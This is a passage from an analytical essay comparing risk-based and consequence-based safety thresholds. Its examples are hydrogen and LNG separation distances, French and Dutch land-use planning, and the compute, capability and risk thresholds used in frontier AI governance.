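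LaFleur gives a reason for each change but does not recalculate the risk at the shorter distance, so it is hard to tell whether a neighbour at 6 metres is still about as safe as the guideline requires. If hydrogen below 8% does not keep burning, flash fires of every size reach only half as far as the 2009 model assumed, and the risk from them falls at every distance. A 1% leak would then harm nobody at 6 metres, since its flame is 3.4 metres long and its flammable cloud extends about 4 metres. But the flame from a 10% leak is 10.6 metres long, which is less than the old separation distance but well beyond the new one. The neighbour therefore bears some risk of jet fire that they would not have faced under the earlier rule.

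LaFleur does name a benefit of shorter distances: more sites can accept hydrogen equipment. This is a legitimate aim for a code, and a distance can be unnecessarily long, but only new evidence about flames can show that the earlier distance was too cautious. Ehrhart and colleagues confirm that the code adopted the new criteria and the safety factor.

### Liquid hydrogen

The distances for liquid hydrogen continued to depend on stored volume for another decade. A task group tried to revise them for the 2020 edition of NFPA 2, decided the work was not ready, and printed a plan for it in an annex. The 2023 edition adopted new distances, all calculated from a leak area equal to 5% of the flow area.

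Ehrhart, Schroeder and Hecht explain where the 5% came from in *Risk Sensitivity Study as the Basis for Risk-Informed Consequence-Based Setback Distances*. They modelled a representative hydrogen storage system with 69 components, 44 of them valves, and pipe 38 millimetres wide. They calculated that the risk to a person fell to 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year at 13.6 metres, which a risk-based rule would have used as the separation distance.

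They then worked backwards from the 13.6 metres given by the risk calculation. For each of three harm criteria (8% hydrogen, 4.7 kW/m² of heat, and a blast pressure of 1 psi), they calculated the hole size that would produce that distance, and they kept the smallest of the three. The code requires the longest of the distances for the three criteria, so a larger hole would have made the required distance longer than 13.6 metres.

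They then repeated the procedure for a range of pipe widths and for 26 cases, each changing one input. In 21 cases, the equivalent leak stayed below 5% of the flow area for every pipe. These included halving the acceptable risk to 10⁻⁵, doubling the number of components, and doubling the probability of ignition. So for liquid hydrogen, the much-debated choice of guideline affected the rule less than some technical assumptions about the fire did.

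Five cases did exceed 5%, and Ehrhart and colleagues judged each of them unrealistic:

- Two cases assumed that the cloud detonates, which means that the flame travels faster than sound. Those were the only two above 10%. Experimenters who ignited outdoor releases had not seen a detonation.
- One assumed that the hydrogen leaves the hole as a liquid well below its boiling point. Experimenters had found it difficult to get liquid out of a nozzle even when they tried.
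- One assumed that a person stays in the heat for 60 seconds instead of 30.
- One used Tsao and Perry's formula for deaths from burns, the harsher of the two that Sandia usually compares.

The case against detonation is fairly good in the open air but less certain among walls and equipment, and the blast model used for the distances leaves out pressure waves reflected off them. The objection to Tsao and Perry's formula is less consistent, because Ehrhart and colleagues use it elsewhere in their justification of the liquid distances to estimate how many lives a shut-off valve might save.

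The 21 cases out of 26 are not a probability, because the team chose extreme cases and changed only one input at a time. It thought that combining several extremes would be misleading. That is sensible for extremes, but a real store could easily have somewhat more valves, somewhat likelier ignition and a somewhat slower escape all at once. The leak frequencies were again borrowed, from gaseous hydrogen and liquefied natural gas, with no records from liquid hydrogen.

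The most convincing support for 5% comes from measurements of hose fittings and doesn't depend on any frequency. When a tanker delivers liquid hydrogen, the driver connects a hose with a bayonet fitting sealed by a rubber ring. Ehrhart and colleagues measured the gap a failed ring would leave in 22 commercial fittings. The gap was below 3% of the flow area in 18 of them and above 5% in only one, which was for an unusually narrow pipe. So 5% is a cautious figure for one common failure, but the measurements don't cover a hose that tears or a driver who pulls away while still connected.

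For a 38-millimetre pipe, the 2023 edition requires these distances:

| What the distance protects | Up to 414 kPa | 414 to 827 kPa | Above 827 kPa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property lines, air intakes, ignition sources | 13.3 m | 14.5 m | 14.9 m |
| People not servicing the system, parked cars, combustible buildings | 9.4 m | 11.1 m | 11.6 m |
| Non-combustible buildings, other gas stores, overhead cables | 8.0 m | 9.5 m | 10.0 m |

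The representative store falls in the middle column, where the property line distance is 14.5 metres, slightly longer than the 13.6 metres from the risk calculation. As with gas, pipe diameter affects the distance more than pressure does. In the same column, a 25-millimetre pipe reduces the property line distance to 9.7 metres. The liquid distances do not include a safety factor of 1.5, because Ehrhart and colleagues considered the 5% leak cautious enough. That leak is more than twice the 2.25% that the gas rule covers once its own safety factor is included.

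The liquid rule also covers explosions in the open, which the 2009 gas study left out. The 2020 edition still had no blast criterion for gaseous hydrogen, and Ehrhart and colleagues suggest that a later edition could add one. The 2023 edition also requires an automatic shut-off valve on liquid hydrogen tanks at public fuelling stations, where untrained people come close to the equipment. The valve does not shorten the required distance, because the analysts could not yet say how much it lowers the risk from unburnt gas and blast.

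Deliveries remain the least certain part of the calculation. Earlier in the work on liquid hydrogen, the NFPA group listed the nine highest-risk accidents, and LaFleur reports that six of them happen while a tanker is filling the tank. They include a ruptured line, a reversed flow caused by human error, and an impact from outside. Ehrhart and colleagues say that the leak frequencies nominally cover such mistakes, but that little data supports them.

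## Changing from one kind of threshold to the other

When a government changes its method for setting limits around hazardous sites, people have usually already built homes and shops up to the old boundaries. New boundaries can free land for building or leave existing buildings inside a danger zone. France added accident frequencies to a consequence-only rule after a disaster. The Netherlands recently added accident zones alongside its calculated risk limits, and an American regulator has proposed letting companies choose between risk-informed and consequence-only methods.

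The French and Dutch rules both carry out a duty in European law. The Seveso II Directive of 1996 required member states to "maintain appropriate distances" in the long term between hazardous sites and homes, public places and sensitive natural areas. Where a site already stood too close, the operator might need extra technical measures instead. Its 2012 replacement keeps a similar duty. Neither directive prescribes a method, and *Risk assessment in decision making related to land-use planning (LUP)* (Salvi and Gaston, 2002) notes that some countries used accident consequences, some probabilities and others fixed tables of distances. As a reason for keeping distances at all, the paper gives a rate of about 3 × 10⁻³ major accidents per site per year, or one in roughly 330 years of operation, calculated by dividing the accidents reported to a European database by the number of hazardous sites.

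### France before Toulouse

In 1990 the French environment ministry published a guide to the accidents that operators had to assume when they calculated safety distances. Operators did not assess how likely these accidents were.

| Type of site | Accident to assume |
|---|---|
| Liquefied fuel gas | A heated tank bursts and its contents burn as a fireball, or a vapour cloud explodes |
| Toxic gas in an ordinary vessel | The whole contents escape at once |
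| Toxic gas in a vessel built to resist outside damage and internal reactions | The pipe with the greatest flow breaks |
| Large tanks of flammable liquid | The largest tank burns, its vapour explodes, or burning liquid boils over |
| Explosives | The largest mass on the site explodes |

The ministry reasoned that people protected against the worst accidents would also be safe from lesser ones. But the list contained an unstated judgement about probability, because an operator with a stronger toxic-gas vessel could assume a broken pipe instead of a total loss.

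Operators calculated one distance at which about 1% of the people exposed would die and another at which irreversible injuries would begin. For exposures longer than a minute, the heat levels were 5 and 3 kW/m². For shorter ones, operators commonly used thermal doses of 1,000 and 600 units. A dose of 1,000 gives a 1.3% chance of death with Eisenberg's formula but about 45% with Tsao and Perry's, so the French distances, like the hydrogen ones, depended on the unsettled choice of formula.

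Lenoble and Chantelauve (2010) report in *Mise en perspective des approches françaises et néerlandaises de prévention de risques* that companies wanted the rule changed, complaining that it put French plants at a disadvantage against European competitors and did little for safety. The ministry answered that fixed accident scenarios suited the way its inspectors worked, and that accident probabilities were not yet known well enough to rely on.

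In 2001 an explosion destroyed the AZF fertiliser plant in Toulouse. The debate that followed gave supporters of using probability a chance to argue for it, even though a disaster might seem to strengthen the case for planning around the worst accident. The ministry set up a working group in 2002 and wanted to introduce probability in stages. Companies took their case to Parliament, and both chambers voted to include probability in the law of 30 July 2003, before anyone had agreed on how to calculate it.

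Salvi and Gaston, who worked at the public institute INERIS, had argued for continuing to base land-use planning on consequences. They wrote that safeguards can fail, so planners need to know how far the damage would then extend. They also argued that consequences are less uncertain than risks, and cited ASSURANCE, a European exercise that compared how different teams assessed chemical plants. The teams' probability estimates for some events ranged from 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.1 × 10⁻³, a 14,000-fold spread. For a release of liquefied ammonia in unfavourable weather, the distance to the first deaths ranged only from 570 to 3,800 metres.

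These figures support Salvi and Gaston less strongly than they seem to, because planners have to restrict an area of land. A circle with a radius of 3,800 metres covers about 45 square kilometres, compared with 1 square kilometre for the shorter distance. Salvi and Gaston accepted that consequence calculations needed tighter rules. They proposed that authorities, companies, mayors and residents agree on standard accidents, counting only the most reliable safeguards, and then negotiate locally over what to build.

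### How the French grid decides a permit

The 2003 law required a method, and the ministry, companies and experts spent two years developing one. Some large companies wanted to use general databases of leak frequencies instead of working from the causes of an accident at the particular site. The ministry eventually let operators choose their method, provided they could justify it, but made clear that it preferred site-specific evidence.

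Under an order of September 2005, the operator gives each possible accident a probability class and a severity class. Class A covers the most frequent accidents, classes B to D each cover a tenfold range, and class E covers everything below 10⁻⁵ per year. The five severity classes, from moderate to disastrous, depend on how many people outside the site the accident could kill or permanently injure.

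The operator marks every accident in a grid of 25 cells, and the authority uses the grid to decide on the permit. Broadly, the plant is not allowed if an accident falls in the worst cells. For accidents in the middle cells, the operator must show that it has taken every measure whose cost is not disproportionate to the benefit. Accidents in the remaining cells require nothing more. Bruno Cahen, who helped write the rules at the ministry, described the method as putting crosses in boxes. When the operator adds a safety measure, a cross moves to a cell with a lower risk.

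Suppose an operator estimates that a large ammonia release will happen 3 × 10⁻⁵ times a year, which is class D. An automatic valve that fails one time in twenty would cut this to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ and move the cross to class E. A second valve might lower the estimate to 10⁻⁷, but the cross would stay in class E.

France kept a consequence-only limit inside its new risk grid. The Danish survey noted that France refused approval, at any frequency, where an accident could expose more than ten people to the most serious effects. Because class E has no lower limit, a company gains nothing by claiming that such an accident is even rarer. An operator refused approval has to store less of the substance, contain its effects or find a site with fewer neighbours.

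For land-use planning, the ministry created a separate scale of seven hazard levels, which combine the probability of an accident with the intensity of its effects at each place. Planners map heat, blast and toxic gas separately so they can match the protection to the danger, for example by requiring a sealed room where gas is the main threat. The old method used lines for death and injury, whereas the new scale lets restrictions ease in steps with distance from the plant.

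The change also gave operators a reason to prevent accidents as well as limit their effects, because making an accident ten times less likely can now determine whether the plant gets a permit.

### Why the French kept classes

Dutch planners also used a consequence-only method at first. The authorities in Rijnmond, the industrial area around the port of Rotterdam, used one in a 1976 policy note, and companies there objected. The authorities then formed a commission, known as COVO, with companies and national ministries. The commission ordered a trial risk assessment of six installations.

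In the trial, the probabilities were uncertain by a factor of 10 to 100, and the commission warned against relying heavily on values below 10⁻⁷ per year. It recommended using risk analysis only for special cases, such as new technologies. The provinces nevertheless made risk analysis their standard method and took many failure frequencies from the COVO study, which had borrowed some of them from nuclear plants. The precise contours on Dutch planning maps are therefore based partly on these uncertain frequencies.

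The two countries also used the calculation for different purposes. Dutch officials used it mainly to decide where people could build, and they judged existing plants by whether they met safety standards. They needed a method that treated every site alike. French officials also used the assessment to make operators reduce the risk at the plant, which required a detailed study of causes. Lenoble and Chantelauve report that a simple fuel-gas depot can have up to fifty dangerous events, and a refinery more than a thousand.

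Cahen gave two reasons for using classes instead of exact numbers. The ministry wanted residents as well as experts to be able to read and discuss the results, and it wanted to smooth over the uncertainty in the estimates. The first reason is stronger. A resident can ask why an accident is in one box and not the next, though answering may still require a specialist. Classes hide small errors, but a very small correction can move an estimate near a boundary into another class.

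### The Dutch attention areas

Before a new planning law, the Omgevingswet, took effect on 1 January 2024, Dutch planners used individual risk and societal risk, which Dutch law calls location-based risk and group risk. *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*, by the Dutch institute for public safety (NIPV), explains that planners still test location-based risk but now use "attention areas" in place of group risk, although group risk does not disappear entirely.

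An attention area is where people inside buildings may have too little protection from an accident without extra measures. Neuvel (2022), in *Externe veiligheid onder de Omgevingswet*, lists the harm criteria that mark its edge. For fires, the edge is where heat falls to 10 kW/m², at which a person outdoors would reach the average threshold for a second-degree burn in about 13 seconds. For explosions, the criterion is a pressure of 100 millibars (about 1.5 psi), except when a tank of liquefied gas bursts in a fireball, where it is 35 kW/m² of heat. For toxic gas, it is a life-threatening concentration indoors. IPLO's *Animatie Aandachtsgebieden Omgevingsplan*, a government guide, shows the areas nested around the site, with fire innermost and gas outermost.

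These are consequence zones, but they don't replace the main Dutch limit. OFGV's *Omgevingsveiligheid*, a guide from a regional environmental agency, confirms that the limits for location-based risk have not changed. Municipalities may not allow vulnerable buildings inside the risk contour, and they need weighty reasons to allow less vulnerable ones. In an attention area outside the contour, they have discretion as long as they guarantee a minimum level of safety.

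Group risk had also lost much of its legal force long before 2024. Lenoble and Chantelauve found in 2010 that only the individual risk curves were binding and that analysts calculated group risk for information. So the new law mainly replaced an advisory number with a map that a municipality has to take into account.

Both chambers of the Dutch parliament had asked for attention areas. The state secretary for infrastructure, Vivianne Heijnen, explained the government's aims in a letter to parliament, *Aanpassing berekeningswijze aandachtsgebieden* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2023). She credited the older risk approach with helping keep the number of major accidents low. The government wanted the new areas to make local authorities think about safety at the start of a building plan, when they can still change the layout.

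After the rules were published in 2018, officials calculated the areas around individual companies. Local authorities and businesses then asked for the method to be reconsidered. Under a proposal from an advisory group that included companies, provinces, municipalities and emergency services, the areas would have ended at the contour where calculated individual risk falls to 10⁻⁸ per year, beyond which the risk counts as negligible.

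Suppose better equipment in the yard with three leak sizes reduced the large leak to once in 2 million years, without changing the frequency of the medium leak. The individual risk between 12 and 40 metres would then be 5 × 10⁻⁹ per year. A cut-off at 10⁻⁸ per year would shrink the area from 40 metres to 12, although the large flame would still reach 40 metres.

Heijnen rejected the cut-off, partly because a study found that at about one company in three, the 10⁻⁸ contour lay inside the site boundary or only just crossed it. In those cases the municipality would have had nothing to consider, even though an accident could affect people well outside the site. She argued that planners should see the full extent of the danger even when the chance is small, because a different layout can sometimes easily protect a whole area.

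That argument works best where a useful measure costs little. It is weaker for toxic clouds, which can spread over very large areas where a municipality can do little. The rules already reflected this. For building plans, the gas-cloud area ends 1,500 metres from the source, while permit decisions and the public map use its full extent. The government also changed the calculation, so analysts now have to consider how long people breathe the gas as well as its concentration, and to use ventilation values that allow for people who can't easily help themselves. The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat expected some gas-cloud areas to grow and others to shrink.

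The areas for the transport of dangerous goods have fixed widths of 30 metres for fire, 200 metres for explosions and 300 metres for gas clouds, mainly because it is hard to predict when a dangerous load will pass.

The sharpest objections concern compulsory building measures. A municipality can designate a "prescription area", where new buildings must have specific protection against fire and explosion. *Voorschriften voor aandachtsgebieden* (2021), by the engineering consultancy DGMR, acknowledges that developers then know at once what they have to do, but it also reports drastic effects on building designs and doubts about whether the measures are proportionate. These doubts are fair for any duty based on consequences alone, because two developers might have to pay for the same protection even if the fire that threatens one building is a thousand times rarer than the fire that threatens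 the other.

### American gas terminals

Liquefied natural gas (LNG) is natural gas cooled until it becomes liquid. A spill can burn as a pool or boil off into a flammable cloud. The American safety rules, Part 193 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, require exclusion zones based on the heat from a fire and the spread of vapour. PolicyRisk, a site that tracks regulations, says they are meant to keep the hazard within the facility's property.

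The regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), last made major changes to these rules in 2004. The rules rely heavily on the 2001 edition of NFPA 59A, the industry's standard for LNG, and PHMSA (2025) acknowledges that many of their concepts date from the 1970s. In 2004, most American LNG plants were fairly small and served the domestic market. Companies have since built huge export terminals, and the NFPA has revised its standard several times. Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy, told clients that adopting the 2023 edition might allow them to choose sites by QRA instead of following the prescriptive rules.

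Companies, Congress and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, had all pressed for new rules. The auditors criticised PHMSA in 2020 for going nearly two decades without reviewing the standards it used. Six gas and oil associations supported an update in joint comments (American Gas Association, 2025). Congress had ordered a "risk-based regulatory approach" to the operation and maintenance of large terminals by the end of 2023, but the order did not cover siting. It also required the new approach to be as safe as the old one.

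PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2025), a notice published that May, asked the public for ideas and for detailed figures on what each possible change would cost or save. It also asked how the rule could best be "deregulatory", but not how much risk a terminal's neighbours should bear.

In October 2026 PHMSA proposed a rule that would give companies two routes for LNG facilities, as National Law Review's *PHMSA Proposes Comprehensive Revisions to Safety Regulations for LNG Facilities* (2026) describes. A company could follow updated prescriptive siting rules from the 2026 edition of NFPA 59A, together with PHMSA's own requirements for hazard analyses and exclusion zones, or it could use the standard's QRA chapter, subject to PHMSA's exceptions and additions. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2026) cites two decades of technical progress and the instructions from Congress as reasons for the proposal.

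The proposal has not yet changed any distance. Comments are due by 4 January 2027, and the siting rules would apply only to facilities built, replaced, moved or significantly altered five years or more after the final rule. Export terminals would still need a permit from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, according to OE Digital's *US Targets Faster LNG Expansion with Proposed Regulatory Overhaul*.

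PHMSA's administrator, Paul Roberti, argues that the proposal improves safety by making it easier to use modern equipment. The government expects savings of $100 million a year, which RTTNews' *Regulations Modified To Fast-track New LNG Infrastructure Projects* (2026) attributes to technologies such as new tank designs and pipes that run inside other pipes. That may justify updating the equipment rules, but it gives little reason to think QRA is a better way to choose a site.

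Even if both methods were sound, the optional route would let companies choose whichever gives the shorter distance at each site. Suppose the prescriptive rules require 300 metres at each of two sites, while a QRA gives 200 metres at one and 400 at the other. Either method alone gives an average of 300 metres. But a company that can choose will use the QRA at the first site and the prescriptive rules at the second, so the average falls to 250. The second site's neighbours would get 300 metres although the QRA gives 400.

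Supporters can answer that a QRA rewards a safer design, which a calculation based on a fixed spill may not, and PHMSA's additions might limit the choice. The regulator could also require companies to calculate and publish both distances, so that neighbours would know when a company had chosen the shorter one.

### Five tests for a proposed change

The European and American cases, together with the hydrogen code, suggest five questions for anyone who proposes changing a threshold:

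1. Which rare accidents would people no longer have protection from?
2. Did the committee choose its guideline before it knew the distances?
3. Does the result survive a tenfold error in the accident frequencies?
4. Does anyone inspect the safeguards that the calculation counts?
5. Who consented to the risk that remains?

#### Rare accidents

Adding frequencies to a rule usually shortens distances because rare accidents then count for less. The proposer should state how far the largest of these accidents reaches, how many people live or work between the old line and the new one, and how often the accident could reach them. If the yard's fence moves from 40 metres to 12, the risk to someone just outside the fence rises from zero to 10⁻⁵ per year, all from the large leak.

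Heijnen's letter does much of this by giving the share of companies where the proposed cut-off would have hidden the danger and explaining what planners would lose. LaFleur's account of the 2016 hydrogen changes does not. Anyone proposing a change in the other direction should state which frequent, smaller accidents the new rule might neglect. The Dutch largely avoided that problem by keeping their risk contours.

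#### The order of decisions

A committee that already knows what distance each guideline would produce can choose the guideline that gives the distance it wants. It may do so without noticing, since a guideline that would close half the existing sites is easy to dismiss as unrealistic. The safest procedure is to publish the guideline, the harm criteria and the accidents to be considered before anyone calculates a distance for a real site.

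Keeping only the guideline fixed is not enough. The hydrogen group cut its property-line distance from 14 metres to about 6 metres by changing the leak size and harm criteria. In the Netherlands, the request to shrink the attention areas came after officials had calculated them for real companies. The French hazard scale would also have trouble passing this test, because its designers built it to produce restrictions that ease with distance.

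Late changes can still be right. For example, the Dutch government adopted a new model for warehouse fires because researchers had learned more about how toxic clouds develop in them. The committee can check a late change by asking whether it would have accepted the same evidence if the result had been larger zones. In the Dutch revision, the new ventilation values did make some zones larger.

#### A tenfold error

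The test uses a factor of ten because errors of that size are common. COVO found uncertainties of a factor of 10 to 100, and the teams in ASSURANCE differed by far more. On the French grid, their lowest estimate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ would fall in class E and their highest, 2.1 × 10⁻³, in class B. A plant could therefore lose its permit over an accident that a different team would have considered rare enough to allow.

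To run the test, the analyst multiplies every accident frequency by ten and recalculates the distance. The yard's 12-metre fence fails because even a threefold error in the frequencies would move it to 40 metres. An attention area passes automatically because it doesn't depend on frequencies. A rule that fails can still be acceptable, but the committee should also publish the longer distance and consider a physical protection that works even if the estimate is wrong, such as a smaller tank.

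#### Inspected safeguards

A limit on calculated risk protects people only while the safeguards work as well as the analyst assumed, whereas a distance in metres protects them even if the operator neglects the plant. In the French depot study, INERIS assumed that an alarm would fail 1% to 10% of the time. If nobody tests the alarm and it starts failing half the time, overfills will be 5 to 50 times as frequent as assumed in the permit.

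The Dutch method has the same weakness in a less visible form. Its standard leak frequencies apply only to plants that meet current safety standards, so someone has to check that each plant does. Salvi and Gaston offer a reasonable compromise for land-use planning by counting only the most reliable safeguards, and only after the authorities and other parties have reviewed them.

PHMSA's proposal would also let operators of federally authorised terminals replace the prescriptive maintenance rules with a risk-based program, which would have to cover equipment integrity, training and changes to the plant. Even so, an operator might use low leak frequencies to justify a site and later use its own analysis to justify less maintenance, which could raise those frequencies. A regulator can prevent this by writing the test intervals assumed in the QRA into the permit and recalculating the risk when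 those intervals change.

#### Consent

Companies pressed for the use of probabilities in France and Rijnmond, and gas companies have pressed for the American update. Their interest in the result doesn't make their arguments wrong, but they don't bear most of the risk beyond the site boundary. The people who do should at least know the risk figure and have someone who can reject it on their behalf.

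The French change only partly meets this standard. Elected members of Parliament voted for the principle, and the ministry chose classes partly so that residents could take part, but companies, experts and officials worked out the method. In the United States, anyone may comment on PHMSA's proposal, but the risk chapter comes from a private standards body, and Congress asked for a risk-based approach only for operating the terminals.

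The Dutch law comes closest to requiring consent. It puts the full attention areas on a public map and lets an elected municipality decide about building in them. But the municipality also has an interest in new housing, and the future residents of that housing have usually not moved in when the council votes.

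## How AI developers and lawmakers set thresholds now

Companies that build the most advanced AI systems, often called frontier AI, decide whether to train or release a model mainly by testing what it can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) divides the limits in use or under discussion into three kinds. A compute threshold is an amount of calculation used to train a model. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires safeguards or a halt. A risk threshold limits how likely a given amount of harm may be. Each has a rough counterpart in the codes for hazardous sites.

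| Threshold | AI example | Counterpart in a safety code |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 10²⁵ operations, in the EU AI Act | A stock limit, such as the 10,000 pounds of hydrogen that brings a site under EPA's program |
| Capability | Finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without human help | A chosen accident, such as a leak of 3% of the flow area |
| Risk | A cap on how far a model may raise the chance of a cyberattack that causes a stated loss | A risk guideline, such as 2 × 10⁻⁵ deaths per year |

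Compute thresholds, like stock limits, are easy to check in advance and mainly decide who has extra duties. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attackers. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

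The comparison between compute limits and hydrogen limits fails because no formula converts computation into harm. A formula can convert the mass of hydrogen in a tank into a blast distance because a kilogram of hydrogen always holds the same energy. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that better algorithms may let developers build high-risk systems with less compute than people once believed. A fixed compute limit can therefore miss small models that are dangerous, and it can also apply to large models that are harmless.

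A capability threshold resembles a credible accident because someone chooses it in advance as serious enough to plan for, without stating a frequency. But a capability is more like the pressure in a hydrogen cylinder than like a leak, because it has no fixed reach. Flammable gas from the hydrogen code's 3% leak spreads 14 metres, whereas the harm from a model's ability to break into computers depends on how many people try to misuse it, how skilled they are and how well their targets are defended.

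A risk threshold for AI has the same form as a risk guideline, but its scope is harder to define. The hydrogen guideline applies to one person at one fence for one year. An AI model can contribute to harm anywhere in the world, and a limit on harm within 12 months could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to build. Where a danger already exists, as with cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues suggest counting only the risk that a model adds. Developers would then have to agree on a baseline, including whether it contains their competitors' models.

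Koessler and colleagues report acceptable frequencies for accidents that kill 1,000 people ranging from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ per year, a 100,000-fold difference, so borrowing a number from another industry would not settle how much risk to allow.

### Using risk to choose the capability

Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds are better founded because they directly limit the harm society cares about. Capability is only a proxy for that harm, but developers can measure it much more reliably. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds to decide whether to release a model.

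A developer following this advice would first set the highest acceptable probability for a given amount of harm. It would then build a risk model, which traces the path from an ability to the harm, for example from laboratory advice to a finished weapon and then deaths. It would use the risk model to estimate the level of ability at which the risk exceeds the limit, and which safeguards would bring the risk back down. The developer would then only have to test whether each new AI model had reached that level.

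The hydrogen group similarly used a risk calculation to choose a leak size. Koessler and colleagues cite a nuclear precedent, in which the NRC uses its safety goals to judge whether reactors need new general requirements.

One advantage of this approach is consistency. A company that sets separate capability thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons may unknowingly accept far more risk from one than from the other. Estimating both risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, would reveal the difference. Koessler and colleagues concede that the estimates would do this even without a limit. Setting a limit also commits the company in advance, which matters because a company with a finished model has strong reasons to decide that its risk is acceptable.

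Estimating likelihood could also relax some rules. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies seemed to consider mostly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, rather than how likely the harm was. A threshold set this way can be too strict if attackers cannot access the model or defences have improved.

The main difficulty is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. Few incidents have occurred, and the worst outcomes may be ones nobody has thought of. Neither AI companies nor governments can make a good estimate alone, because the companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold intelligence about attackers and weak points in society.

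Companies also have an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could check the figures, or require companies to ask different experts about different stages of an attack, so that no one expert controls the result. For a biological weapon, the stages might run from the initial idea to the release. Splitting the estimate makes it harder to manipulate, but errors can multiply across stages. If the experts on five stages each guess half the true probability, the combined estimate is 32 times too low.

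Estimates that are too poor to decide whether to release a model may also be too poor to set a capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues answer that the estimates should only inform either decision, alongside expert judgement and principles of safe design. A company could keep a capability threshold that seems too lax given its own estimate, if it had good reason to distrust the estimate. This position is consistent, but it makes it easy for a company to dismiss an inconvenient result.

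A rough estimate can still rule out some options. The hydrogen group could not use its calculation to choose between leaks of 1%, 3% and 10%, but it could rule out 0.1%. An AI risk estimate might likewise rule out a capability threshold that is far too high. The hydrogen group had leak records to start from, but an AI developer would have to rely mostly on modelling and expert judgement.

### Whether to wait for better numbers

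The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, says that risk thresholds could guide decisions more directly once robust estimates exist, but considers them hard to apply for now. Aviation regulators can set a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have records of failures and understand how aircraft fail, whereas AI developers have few comparable records and a limited understanding of how their models fail. The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) adds that aviation rules mostly address unintended failures, while AI developers must also plan for people who deliberately misuse a model.

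The Forum's members would have to comply with any strict limit, so they have an interest in waiting. But independent researchers share their technical concern. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) report answers from 166 of the 379 experts they invited. Participants generally agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking, and that companies may underestimate risks to stay below a threshold. They also agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. The survey did not ask whether thresholds are a good tool, so it is weak evidence of support for them.

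The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises a workshop where experts from the nuclear and aviation industries met AI developers and researchers. Some participants warned that the risks of AI systems are hard to estimate because the systems are new, constantly changing and useful for almost anything. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

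The nuclear example supports starting to estimate AI risks early. Farmer proposed his limit line in 1967, when commercial reactors had been running for little more than a decade. But reactor engineers could build up an estimate from the failure rates of pumps and valves, many of which other industries also used. An AI model has no comparable set of parts with known failure rates, so the nuclear example gives little reason to expect the first AI estimates to be accurate.

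A better argument for explicit probabilities is that, as Koessler and colleagues point out, a company that releases a model accepts some level of risk whether or not it writes the number down. Some of the OECD participants' concerns count against explicit probabilities, because a precise number can hide the value judgements behind it. Publishing the assumptions with the number would address much of this concern. It would also let outsiders see whether they disagree about the likelihood of harm or about how much risk to accept.

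### Where probability enters the current rules

Schuett and colleagues note that the EU AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Koessler and colleagues identify two other provisions that appear to require some estimate of likelihood. Measures for general-purpose models with systemic risk must consider "severity and probability", and the risk remaining in a high-risk AI system must be "judged to be acceptable". Neither provision specifies how much risk is acceptable. The Act's numerical threshold for general-purpose models, 10²⁵ operations, measures neither probability nor severity.

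OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company applies the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). It covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A limit line on an F-N curve needs both a number of deaths and a frequency. This definition gives a number of deaths but no numerical frequency, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable" and "material".

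OpenAI says in the same document that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It does not release a model if the remaining risk, after safety margins, is above an acceptable level. But the tiers it uses to assess these risks mostly describe what a model can do. A model reaches the top tier for cyberattacks, for example, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI therefore considers probability by checking whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and then judging the safeguards.

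OpenAI's internal rules, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), work in much the same way. According to OpenAI (2026), they remain the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. They define severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The financial figure is hundreds of times the one in the legal framework, so an incident could count as severe under the legal framework but fall far short of the internal threshold.

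OpenAI tracks a type of capability only if severe harm from it is "plausible", which means the harm is possible because someone can identify a causal path to it. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI may release it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI considers how likely the harm is at this stage, but its framework sets no maximum probability. A group of senior staff makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

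The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High standard "super vague" and says it is very unclear what level of assurance would be enough. OpenAI could address this by setting a maximum probability. It could also publish the test results it requires from each safeguard, which would be easier to check than a probability and would not require estimating the number of attackers.

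Other developers have used a similar two-stage structure. They test whether a model has a dangerous capability and, if it does, they judge whether the safeguards leave an acceptable risk. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum described this structure as typical of developers' frameworks, but it found that developers measured risk against different baselines:

| Developer | Baseline in mid-2025 |
|---|---|
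| Anthropic | What was possible in 2023, for the assessment before safeguards |
| Google | Could adjust security if a model was no more capable than widely available ones that had not caused severe harm |
| Meta | Outcomes that existing tools, including other frontier models, could not already produce |
| OpenAI | Could adjust safeguards if a rival released a similar model without comparable protections |

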